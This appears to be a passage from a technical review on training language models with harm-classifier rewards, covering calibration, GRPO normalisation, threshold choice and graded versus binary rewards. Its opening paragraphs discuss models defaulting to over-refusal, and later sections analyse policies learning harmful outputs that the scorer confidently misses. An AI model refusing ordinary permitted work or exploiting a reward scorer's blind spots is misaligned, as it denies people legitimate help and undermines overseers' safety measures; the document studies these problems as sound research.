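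Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers judged 90% of responses safe with this method and 87% with refusal training. They found the response from the model trained with this method more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. In automatic grading, the model trained with this method was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity, as one would expect if harmful responses that the classifier missed now earned more reward. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably less severe.

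One way to avoid that incentive is to reward safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness only on harmless ones, as Lee and colleagues did. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, use such a mixture to stop the policy from defaulting to refusals. They add a second pair of opposing rewards on the harmful prompts, one for exploring harmful ideas in the written-out reasoning and one for a safe final answer. They hope that a model that has thought through the harmful reading of a request will be better at recognising when a request is harmless.

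They report that a combined score for safety under attack and compliance with harmless requests rose from 0.892 with the mixture alone to 0.930 with the reward for harmful reasoning. Each score is an average over four training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The scores look better than they are because they are quadratic means of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares). A model that refused everything would have a safety of 1 and a compliance of 0, and would still score 0.71. The harmonic mean that Mu and colleagues use would give it 0.

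Kim and Kumar took their harmless prompts from ordinary instruction-following tasks. Judging by the results of Xue and colleagues, harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones might reduce over-refusal further, without rewarding the model for harmful reasoning.

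## Calibration: whether the size of the score can be trusted

When a reward combines helpfulness with harm, the size of the harm score determines how much riskier a more helpful answer can be and still earn a higher reward. That size depends on the classifier's calibration as well as its ranking.

*Ranking* is the ability to score harmful outputs above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies, and its usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort a scorer's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

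ECE = Σ (*n*b / *N*) · |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *n*b is the number of outputs in bin *b* and *N* is the total. If 900 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 are right 90% of the time, and 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.70 are right 70% of the time, the ECE is 0.045.

A scorer with a low ECE can still be useless. If 20% of outputs are harmful, a scorer that gives every output 0.2 has an ECE of zero, but a policy can't learn anything from it. ECE can also miss errors, because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both count as a confidence of 0.9. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and 80% of the outputs scored 0.9 are harmful but none of those scored 0.1 are. Then 90% of the verdicts are right, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is again zero even though every score is 0.1 too high. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the truth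 (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), penalises both failures.

### Methods that use the size of the score

Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the lowest harm score. It uses only the ranking, so rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change the result. If 20% of a model's outputs are harmful and the scorer ranks them perfectly, the best of eight is harmful only when all eight are, about once in 390,000 attempts.

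Training with a KL penalty uses differences between scores. The optimal policy weights each output's starting probability by exp(*r*(*y*) / β), and *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that this optimum is unique. (Some papers, including *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), write β for the inverse of this β.) With a reward of 1 − *s* and a β of 0.1, a harmful output scored 0.9 and a harmless one scored 0.1 differ by 0.8 in reward, which cuts the odds of the harmful output by a factor of exp(8), or about 3,000. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the order is the same but the factor is exp(2), or about 7. A policy that starts with a harm rate of 20% ends at 0.008% with the first pair of scores and 3.3% with the second.

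If a classifier's score *s* is calibrated, 1 − *s* is a natural size for the reward because it equals the average reward a perfect judge would give to outputs with that score. For example, if 30% of the outputs scored 0.3 are harmful, a judge that gives 1 for harmless outputs and 0 for harmful ones would give them 0.7 on average.

### Distortions that training can undo

A developer who discovers that all the scores are squeezed towards the middle can correct for it by lowering β. If scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is a quarter of what it was, and a β of 0.025 restores the factor of 3,000. A constant added to every score on a prompt needs no correction, because the optimum depends only on score differences between outputs to the same prompt. Reward models trained on human comparisons depend on this. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that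 such comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift for each prompt, so its level can't be compared across prompts.

Standard GRPO corrects the scale of the scores when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two harmful and six harmless answers, the advantages are −1.73 and +0.58 whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.4.

The division also enlarges differences that should stay small. A group scored 0.03 and 0.02 in the same pattern gets the same advantages, although the answers hardly differ in risk if the scorer is calibrated. In the early steps of their Llama runs on Jev's probabilities, Lee and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.06 in groups that carried any signal, so the division magnified the differences about 17 times. GRPO rescales the reward but not the KL penalty, so the penalty's effective strength varies from prompt to prompt.

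Some methods deliberately ignore the size of the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, which replaces the rewards in a group with their ranks, on the grounds that a reward model trained on comparisons has only learned an order. *InfAlign* (2024) does something similar, which it calls "calibration". It replaces a reward with its quantile among the starting model's outputs to the same prompt, so rescaling the rewards has no effect if their order stays the same. These methods make sense when the sizes of the rewards are arbitrary, but with a harm classifier they would treat the worst of eight harmless answers much like a dangerous one.

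### Uneven distortion

Changing β multiplies every score difference by the same amount, so it cannot correct scores that exaggerate some differences and understate others. Suppose a borderline answer has a 30% chance of being harmful and an ordinary one has a 2% chance. With calibrated scores and a β of 0.1, training cuts the odds of the borderline answer relative to the ordinary one by a factor of 16. If an overconfident scorer gave them 0.02 and 0.01, the factor would be only 1.1.

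Overconfidence is the usual fault, and the standard remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides the logit log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) by a constant *T* fitted on labelled examples. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, fitted *T* for six general-purpose language models acting as harm scorers. *T* ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE on held-out items fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking and doesn't change the decisions of a filter with a threshold of 0.5. It does change a reward of 1 − *s*. With *T* = 9, scores of 0.0001 and 0.01 become about 0.26 and 0.37. At a β of 0.1, the original gap between the scores cuts the odds of the riskier answer by a factor of 1.1, and the new gap cuts them by a factor of 3. If the reward were the logit itself, temperature scaling would have the same effect as changing β.

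Scorers that reason in writing before they answer are especially prone to giving extreme scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that one reasoning guard gave 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. A guard that gave only a label had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the extreme scores to the written reasoning, which has usually stated the conclusion by the time the model reaches its verdict. The probability of the verdict given that reasoning is therefore close to 0 or 1.

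One proposed remedy is to sample several lines of reasoning and average the resulting probabilities. Compared with a single deterministic answer, averaging 16 or 32 samples raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05. But a single random sample already raised it by 0.03, and averaging eight samples did no better than that, so the benefit of averaging is uncertain. Averaging would also multiply the compute needed to score each output during reinforcement learning.

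### The exchange rate with helpfulness

Even a uniform distortion of the harm score matters when the reward includes another term. Suppose the reward is helpfulness − 2*s*, where *s* is the harm score. A detailed answer has a helpfulness of 0.9, and a refusal has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a harm score of 0. The detailed answer gets the higher reward as long as its harm score is below 0.35. If its true chance of being harmful is 0.5 but the scorer gives it 0.3, its reward is 0.3 instead of −0.1, which is higher than the refusal's 0.2.

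Neither β nor GRPO's division can correct this, since both rescale the whole sum. Raising the weight from 2 to about 3.3 would correct it, but the developer would need calibration data to choose that weight. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves more generally that rescaling the individual rewards can change which outputs GRPO and Dr. GRPO favor.

MO-GRPO and a related method, *GDPO* (2026), therefore normalise each reward separately. This removes any dependence on arbitrary units, but when all the answers to a prompt are harmless, it gives tiny differences in harm score the same weight as large differences in helpfulness. In its helpfulness–safety experiments, *ORPG* (2026) instead adjusts both scores using fixed statistics from held-out data, subtracts each group's mean, and then applies a common scale to both, so small differences in harm within a group are not automatically magnified.

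Even when the exchange rate is correct, training may not produce a model that trades off objectives at that rate. *GDPO* reports that a model often concentrates on the easier objective regardless of the weights. With a harm scorer, the easier objective is probably low harm, because the model can achieve it by refusing.

### Why calibration can survive training

In the idealised KL optimum, a scorer calibrated on the starting model's outputs stays calibrated after training, even though training changes what the policy writes.

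Suppose the reward depends on the output only through its harm score, and the scorer always gives the same text the same score. All outputs to a prompt that share a score then have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, exp(*r*/β) divided by a constant for that prompt. Their proportions relative to one another stay the same, and so does the harmful share among them:

P(harmful | score *s*, prompt *x*) is the same after training as before

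This holds for any β above zero and any way of turning scores into rewards. Best-of-*n* sampling has the same property if it breaks ties at random.

The KL divergence gives another way to see this. Rad and colleagues split it into a part for the balance between good and bad answers and further parts for the mix within each group. The same split works if we group outputs by score. Changing the mix within a score increases the KL penalty without increasing the reward, so the optimal policy leaves that mix unchanged.

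The table follows 1,000 outputs to one prompt, with a calibrated scorer, a reward of 1 − *s* and a β of 0.1.

| | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs scored 0.05 (5% harmful) | 800 | 999.9 |
| Outputs scored 0.80 (80% harmful) | 200 | 0.1 |
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| True harm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Precision at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.002 |

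The average score still equals the harm rate after training, so the developer can use it to measure the remaining harm. Recall has dropped sharply because nearly all the remaining harm is among outputs that score 0.05. The harm rate can't fall below 5% because outputs with the same score get the same reward.

This is the reverse of the earlier calculations with random errors, where recall held steady and precision fell. If training removes harm by moving the policy away from high scores, the scores stay calibrated but recall falls. If something else reduces harm equally at every score, recall holds steady but the scores become too high. Lee and colleagues' runs seem to fall between these two cases, since the share of harm that Jev confidently passed usually rose, but by much less than in this table.

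### What breaks the argument

The argument applies to each prompt separately, but researchers nearly always measure calibration across many prompts at once. Suppose half the starting model's outputs to each of two prompts score 0.3, and that these outputs are harmful 50% of the time on prompt A and 10% of the time on prompt B. Across both prompts, 30% of them are harmful, so the score looks calibrated. The other outputs score 0.9 on prompt A and 0.05 on prompt B. Training with a β of 0.1 moves almost all outputs on prompt A to the score of 0.3 and reduces that score's share on prompt B from 50% to 8%. Across both prompts, 47% of the outputs scored 0.3 are now harmful, although the harmful share at each score has not changed on either prompt.

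Harm scorers respond to the prompt in ways that make this likely. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked guard models to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the average harm score rose by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard and 0.29 for WildGuard, but by only 0.008 for ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging responses. If the rise were the same for every answer to a prompt, subtracting the group average would remove it from the training signal, but the scores would still be unreliable estimates of how much harm remains.

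A helpfulness term does more damage, because it makes the reward differ between outputs with the same harm score. In the table, 5% of the outputs scored 0.05 are harmful. Suppose the harmful ones comply fully and have a helpfulness of 0.9, while the harmless ones have 0.5. If the reward adds helpfulness to 1 − *s*, the optimal policy at a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of harm among these outputs by exp(4), or about 55. The harmful share rises from 5% to 74%, although all these outputs still score 0.05.

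The classifier would stay calibrated in this setting only if its calibration held at every combination of harm score and helpfulness. A developer can check this by measuring calibration separately for more and less helpful outputs.

A real policy also learns through features that outputs share, so outputs with the same score gain probability at different rates. Harmful outputs scored 0.05 may gain more than others with that score if they resemble harmless outputs that earn high rewards, or less if they are rare. In a run that stops well short of the KL optimum, these effects may matter more than the optimum does.

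### A test on mathematics

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration on a policy's own outputs throughout training in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. The task was mathematics, so they could check answers against a key. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the key. They adjusted its scores with two parameters, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the judge and used its probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B over 100 steps. They used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation, so the size of the score reached the update unchanged.

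For comparison, they ran the same training with a judge that used the same underlying model and calibration procedure but took its score from next-word probabilities.

| | Calibrated judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on the policy's outputs | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
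| MATH-500 after training (72.2% before) | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The gap between reward and accuracy stayed almost constant for the calibrated judge, so training did not noticeably worsen its calibration. Its ECE had been 4.8% on the answers used to fit it, which suggests that most of the loss of calibration came from moving to a new model's answers. But this was a gentle test, since the policy's accuracy rose by less than five points, the reward contained only the judge's score, and the figures pool all the prompts.

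Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. The 1.3-point difference on MATH-500 has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, with one run per judge. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which left little for a better judge to improve. The calibrated judge also ranked answers better, so even a clear gain would not have shown that calibration was the cause.

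Calibration failed when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on 1,758 problems that the model mostly got wrong. The judge's average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but the true rate was 0.17. The equivalent error in harm scoring would be to underestimate harm on the prompts where it is most common. The judge still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, and the policy trained on its scores reached 74.1% on MATH-500, against 75.3% for a policy trained with the answer key, a difference within the noise.

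Agnihotri and Kapoor blame overconfidence for the weaker result, because wrong answers earned 0.41 on average and correct ones 0.73. But this reward also gave partial credit for correct steps. The judge's probability alone can't have earned wrong answers more than 0.28 on average, so at least 0.13 of their average reward came from partial credit.

They suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers. They had not tried this on hard mathematics, but recalibrating on 100 labelled answers to coding problems reduced the judge's ECE on code from 14.2% to 9.0%. For a harm scorer, this suggests drawing the calibration examples from the prompts used in training, with enough difficult ones to check calibration on those separately.

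### Measured calibration of guard models

Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement of a harm scorer's ECE during training, so the available figures come from fixed test sets. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Even the best had an average ECE of 11.4% when judging responses. The models' confidence was often between 90% and 100%, including on many wrong verdicts.

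Calibration also depended heavily on which model wrote the responses. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. A policy in training is in effect a series of slightly different models, so an ECE measured on another model's outputs is a poor guide to the classifier's calibration on the policy's outputs.

Newer measurements are mostly lower, but they vary a great deal for the same guard.

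| Guard model | Liu and colleagues, responses | Lek and colleagues, seven test sets | Hu, six balanced test sets | Lee and colleagues, WildGuardTest responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 24.0% | 9.5% | 15.5% | 4.9% |
| WildGuard | 18.8% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | – | 11.9% | 17.8% | – |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | – | 13.8% | – | – |
| LLaDA-Guard | – | 8.8% | – | – |
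| Jev | – | – | – | 1.4% |

Lek and colleagues propose a new model, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. They credit this comparison for the model's better calibration.

Part of the variation comes from the test sets. Qwen3Guard's ECE is 3.2% on one set of responses and 26.9% on a set of prompts from OpenAI. Llama Guard 3 is particularly badly calibrated on BeaverTails, a set of question-and-answer pairs, where *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found an ECE of 23–25% even after training that had substantially reduced it. But the test sets can't explain all of the variation, because Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 15.9% for WildGuard on the WildGuardTest responses, almost three times what Lee and colleagues found on the same responses. The two teams may have extracted the probability from the model differently. A developer should therefore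 measure calibration on the exact number that will enter the reward.

An average ECE can also hide which class the errors fall in. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Its ECE was 6.3% on harmless items and 31.0% on harmful ones. After temperature scaling, its overall ECE improved, but it didn't detect any more harmful items.

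Jev has the best ECE in the table, 1.4%, but it confidently missed about as many harmful responses as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did. It gave confident verdicts on about 1,300 of the 1,609 responses, and 30 of those verdicts (2.3%) were misses. A perfectly calibrated scorer that gave 1,300 responses a harm score of 0.023 would also be expected to miss about 30 harmful ones. ECE measures how well the scores match the rate of harm, but not whether the misses share a property that a policy could learn to produce.

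## Where to put the threshold

A developer who turns harm scores into verdicts has to choose a threshold, which sets both recall and the false-alarm rate. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the pairs of rates a scorer can reach, with recall on the vertical axis, the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, and one point for each threshold. If the threshold is above every score, the scorer flags nothing and both rates are 0, at the bottom left. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right until the scorer flags everything and both rates are 1. Random flagging gives the diagonal between these corners. *J* is the height of a point above that diagonal, as Rad and colleagues point out, and AUROC is the area under the whole curve.

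Suppose one scorer's curve passes through two points. Setting A is the running example, with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Setting B has a higher threshold, a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.005.

### Costs, *J* and *J*/σ

For a filter with calibrated scores, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Passing an output with score *s* costs *s* times the cost of a miss, on average, and flagging it costs 1 − *s* times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

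*s* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The harm rate affects the scores but not this threshold. If the harm rate falls from 20% to 1% and nothing else changes, an output that should have scored 0.5 should now score about 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the filter should let it through. The operating point therefore moves along the curve as harm becomes rarer. With this weighting of errors, A has the lower expected loss when more than about 0.7% of outputs are harmful, and B has the lower expected loss below that.

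Maximising *J* doesn't account for the harm rate or how bad each type of error is. It leads to choosing A in every case, because A has the higher *J* (0.85 against 0.595). With calibrated scores, *J* is highest when the threshold equals the harm rate, so at a harm rate of 2% the rule flags everything scored above 0.02. An operator would want that only if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

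*J* makes more sense for a reward because, when errors are random, it equals the expected reward gap between harmless and harmful outputs. Dr. GRPO's expected signal is therefore largest at the threshold setting with the highest *J*, whatever the harm rate. Standard GRPO divides by σ, which depends on the harm rate, so the gap in advantage is *J*/σ. The table gives this gap for very large groups and for groups of eight.

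| Harm rate | A, very large groups | B, very large groups | A, groups of 8 | B, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.30 | 1.58 | 1.17 |
| 20% | 2.05 | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.35 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.25 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2% | 3.40 | 4.62 | 2.06 | 1.54 |

In very large groups, A gives the stronger signal until the harm rate falls to just under 9%, and B does after that. At a harm rate of 2%, 71% of B's flags are correct, compared with 27% of A's. The best threshold at the start of training can therefore stop being the best as training lowers the harm rate.

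With groups of eight, though, A stays ahead at every harm rate. *J*/σ puts no limit on how much GRPO can magnify a rare flag. At a harm rate of 2%, it implies an advantage of −7.6 for an output that B flags, but the only flagged output in a group of eight gets −2.65, however rare flags are.

The figures for groups of eight come from an identity that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove for rewards of 0 or 1. If *k* of the *G* outputs pass, the GRPO update for that prompt is

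σ*k* · (average gradient of the passed outputs − average gradient of the flagged ones), with σ*k* = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*

With random errors and a flag rate of *q*, this makes the expected gap in advantage *J* times the average of σ*k*, divided by *q*(1 − *q*). At a harm rate of 2%, B's gap is larger than A's only with more than about 40 outputs per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, which would be enough, but Lee and colleagues used only 8. B's updates would still be less noisy because more of its flags are correct, so a developer might prefer B with a higher learning rate. Nobody seems to have compared two thresholds on the same harm scorer in this way.

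### Groups with identical verdicts

A group whose outputs all receive the same verdict has a σ*k* of 0 and teaches the policy nothing. The probability of this is

*q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*

At a flag rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight are uniform, compared with fewer than 1% at a flag rate of 50%. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with known solve rates for one model. At those solve rates, 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%, but no group size would reduce it below about 11%, the share of problems that the model always or never solved.

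When all eight answers in a group are harmless, they should get equal rewards, so even a perfect scorer would give uniform rewards in 85% of groups at a harm rate of 2%. The threshold causes a loss when it removes a difference that was present in the scores. At the same harm rate, A gives uniform rewards in 57% of groups and B in 87%. A's figure is below the perfect scorer's only because A raises so many false alarms.

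*Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that dropping the division by σ does not restore the signal, because every reward in a uniform group still equals the group's average. DAPO, the GRPO variant that Egashira and colleagues used, discards such groups and samples replacements. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a study of models that judge image quality, gives a typical example of the extra computation this requires. Under GRPO, 15.75% of its groups had no variation in reward. Replacing them improved the results slightly but took 1.87 times as many sampled outputs and about 40% more training time, so the final system went back to GRPO.

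Resampling has another drawback for harm scorers. When harm is rare, a group is usually mixed because of a false alarm. With setting A and a harm rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% of flags are correct, so if a training run keeps only mixed groups, nearly all its updates would come from the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer mistakenly flags one kind of useful answer, such as detailed medical advice, resampling would remove that kind of answer faster.

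The Qwen team's screening removed prompts with uniform groups before training, but more groups can become uniform as the policy changes. Qwen3-235B rated 99.7% of outputs safe by the end of the guard-only runs. If the scorer passed the same share, about 98% of groups of eight would have been uniform by then. If Qwen3Guard supplied the verdicts for the screening, the screening also removed prompts where every response was harmful but the scorer missed all of them. Training could then neither reinforce those misses directly nor correct them.

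### Misses that repeat, and the strict end of the curve

The comparison of A and B assumes that the scorer judges an output independently each time. Most scorers return the same score for the same text, so moving from A to B creates systematic misses, because harmful outputs that score between the two thresholds now pass every time. Training can reach any of these outputs that the policy writes often enough, and they earn a reward of 1, slightly more than the 0.995 that harmless outputs earn on average. B could therefore produce the worse policy even if it trains faster at first.

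In the earlier KL calculation with a very small β, A reduces the harm rate from 20% to 2.6%, while B reduces it only to 9.1%. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that as β shrinks, the optimal policy matches rejection sampling, which draws outputs from an unchanged model until one passes.

They then ask how far repeated sampling can go with an imperfect scorer. Their "positive" is a correct answer, so their results about the bottom left of the ROC curve apply to the top right of a harm scorer's curve, where the threshold is so low that nearly everything is flagged. In harm-scoring terms, their limit is

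final odds of harm = starting odds × slope of the ROC curve at the top right

At that end, the slope compares how often harmful and harmless outputs receive the very lowest scores. Suppose a scorer separates 95% of harmful outputs perfectly but gives the other 5% the same spread of scores as harmless ones. The slope is then 0.05. If 20% of outputs are harmful to begin with, no threshold can bring the harm rate below 1.2%, however many outputs the system samples. Best-of-*n* sampling has the same limit.

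You can't infer this limit from the scorer's average quality, as measured by its AUROC of 0.975. Dorner and colleagues show that only the AUROC and the starting accuracy matter for best-of-two sampling, so any scorer with an AUROC of 0.975 would reduce harm from 20% to 4.8%. With more samples, a scorer whose ROC curve is flat at the top right could bring harm close to zero, while the scorer with the blind spot would bring it down only to 1.2%. Dorner and colleagues also prove that results from drawing few samples are compatible with very different limits.

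Their experiments show the same thing on mathematics. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of several questions, had various language models score them, and predicted accuracy closely from the resulting ROC curves. On one question, best-of-*n* accuracy was almost the same for all the scorers with up to three samples and then diverged. Over a full set of grade-school problems, two scorers of different sizes looked equally good until the number of samples grew. Rejection sampling did better than best-of-*n* for the same number of samples, but the gap closed as that number increased.

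These results are about resampling, and Dorner and colleagues suggest only that the same limit might apply to reinforcement learning. A real training run can do worse if the KL penalty is weak, or better if the policy learns to avoid harm the scorer doesn't detect because it resembles harm the scorer detects.

A very low threshold also trains the policy to refuse, because the reward then passes only the outputs that the harm scorer rates safest, and those are mostly refusals. The ROC curve doesn't show this problem because it counts refusals and useful safe answers equally, as harmless outputs. Two thresholds with the same false-alarm rate can therefore have quite different effects on helpfulness.

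### Strict and loose labels

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is in effect a band around the threshold. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team trained a stricter and a more permissive version of the classifier by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and labelled an item controversial when the two disagreed. Users can then count the band as harmful (strict treatment) or safe (loose treatment).

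The choice between strict and loose treatment mattered less for responses, which a reward scores, than for the user prompts discussed earlier. The largest model's F1 on SafeRLHF was 70.5 with strict treatment and 64.2 with loose, but the difference was at most 1.6 points on the other six English response sets. These sets are fixed, however, and a policy changes its answers during training. Under loose treatment it can earn the full reward for controversial answers, so it may come to write many more of them than any test set contains.

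The guard-only reward used strict treatment, but the formula for the hybrid reward applies its largest penalty to answers that are "unsafe". If that excludes controversial answers, the hybrid reward both added helpfulness and switched to loose treatment, and a helpful controversial answer kept its full score. This could explain part of the safety gap between the two rewards, along with the scorer's misses and the pressure against refusing. A run of the hybrid reward with strict treatment would separate these causes.

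### Verdicts and graded scores

A binary reward is the same for every output on the same side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer scored 0.49 gets the same reward as one scored 0.02. A graded reward of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the score, gives these answers 0.51 and 0.98, so the policy still gains by becoming safer once its scores are below the threshold.

Lee and colleagues tested this difference by training Llama on rewards from the same judge, Jev, with and without a threshold. The table shows the share of harmful-prompt groups in which all eight rewards were equal, and the harm rate on those prompts in the first 50 steps and in steps 150–299. Each cell gives results for two random seeds. They measured harm with Qwen3Guard.

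| Reward | Groups with equal rewards | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 75%; 70% | 10.3% → 3.0%; 13.9% → 4.0% |
| Jev's verdict at 0.5 | 92%; 92% | 17.1% → 16.5%; 19.5% → 12.4% |
| GPT-4o mini's verdict | 88%; 87% | 13.5% → 10.3%; 20.9% → 13.2% |

With Jev's verdict as the reward, the harm rate hardly fell in one seed, and the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both. The responses behind that rise scored at most 0.07, far below the threshold of 0.5, so the policy wasn't simply producing responses that scored just under it. More likely, the verdict removed all pressure to lower scores that were already between 0 and 0.5. This erased the small differences between a refusal and a subtly harmful answer, which GRPO magnifies when the reward is a probability.

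The evidence is clearer for a task where researchers can measure quality exactly. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw a box around an object in an image and scored each box by its overlap with the correct one. The columns show how often the trained models reached two levels of overlap.

| Training reward | At least 0.75 | At least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if overlap exceeds 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
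| 1 if overlap exceeds 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Overlap itself | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each binary reward worked well up to its threshold but poorly beyond it, and sampling more outputs did not help. The graded run also used a different training objective, which may explain part of its lead. But the two binary runs used the same objective, and their results differ exactly where their thresholds differ.

Graded rewards have a drawback too, since they reinforce mediocre outputs. Suppose that on one prompt the policy gives a half-harmful answer (scored 0.4) 90% of the time, an openly harmful one (scored 0.9) 9% of the time, and a refusal (scored 0) 1% of the time. The table shows how fast each answer's logit initially changes in the simple softmax model used earlier.

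| Reward | Half-harmful answer | Openly harmful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, 1 − *s* | +0.037 | −0.041 | +0.004 |
| Verdict, threshold 0.5 | +0.081 | −0.082 | +0.001 |
| Verdict, threshold 0.3 | −0.009 | −0.001 | +0.010 |

The graded reward first makes the half-harmful answer more common relative to the refusal, because that answer earns an above-average reward and the policy already writes it so often. Shang and colleagues analysed this kind of stall. A threshold of 0.3 avoids the problem by giving the half-harmful answer no reward. A threshold of 0.5 makes it worse, because the reward then does nothing to move the policy away from that answer.

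The low threshold of 0.3 only helps if the policy sometimes refuses. If it refuses 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no refusals, and every answer in those groups earns zero. The graded reward would at least move the policy away from openly harmful answers in the meantime.

A second objection is that small differences in score may mean nothing. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model *oversensitive* if it gives different scores to equally good answers. When a prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one popular reward model gave −1.3 to the answer Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. A player who won nothing that year got −18.8. A policy can learn whatever causes such differences. If a group's scores differ for no other reason, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation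 makes these differences as large as real differences in quality.

Viswanathan and colleagues measure this with two probabilities. *Discriminative ability* is the chance that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than a tolerance ε, and *specificity* is the chance that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. In their model, true quality comes in steps, and the score can be off by up to half a step in either direction. With ε measured in steps, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average reaches its maximum of 5/6 at ε = 2/3, whereas a threshold midway between two levels of quality gives 1 for both.

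The proof assumes that errors are too small for a bad answer to outscore a good one. A harm scorer that confidently misses harmful answers breaks that assumption, and a threshold cannot correct those misses. The practical method doesn't require knowing the right threshold. It runs the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, uses the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is, and groups answers whose scores can't be reliably distinguished. On tests of instruction following and mathematics, policies trained on these grouped rewards were never significantly worse than those trained on raw scores, and they were often much better.

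In several other tasks, the form of the reward made little difference. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), models learning to use tools reached an average accuracy of 48.2 with partial credit for overlapping words and 48.0 with a reward for exact answers. In *R3S* (2026), a model learning to translate mathematics problems reached 46.8% accuracy with half credit for translations that lost some of the meaning, and 47.4% with a binary reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends binary rewards when the model already succeeds sometimes, and warns that a policy can raise a graded score without improving if the score isn't the real goal.

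For harm, Lee and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant evidence, and it favours the graded score. However, it covers only one judge and one policy, with two seeds. Its threshold of 0.5 is also high for a judge whose errors are nearly all misses, so a lower threshold might have done better. The experiment did not test anything between the two extremes, such as a reward with three or five levels. A few levels, with boundaries where the scorer can reliably tell outputs apart, would keep some training pressure on outputs below the main threshold without rewarding differences that are only noise.

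### When to consult a stronger judge

Some systems add a second threshold, τ, for the first scorer's confidence. If its confidence is below τ, a stronger and more expensive judge classifies the response instead. Lee and colleagues chose the lowest τ at which the first scorer's confident classifications were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples. That gave 0.93, so they used the classification from their first scorer, Jev, when its score was below 0.07 or at least 0.93. The rest, 19.4% of the responses in the WildGuardTest set, went to the stronger judge. When a new version of Jev came out, the same rule would have lowered τ to 0.86, but that change depended on one or two examples, and they kept 0.93.

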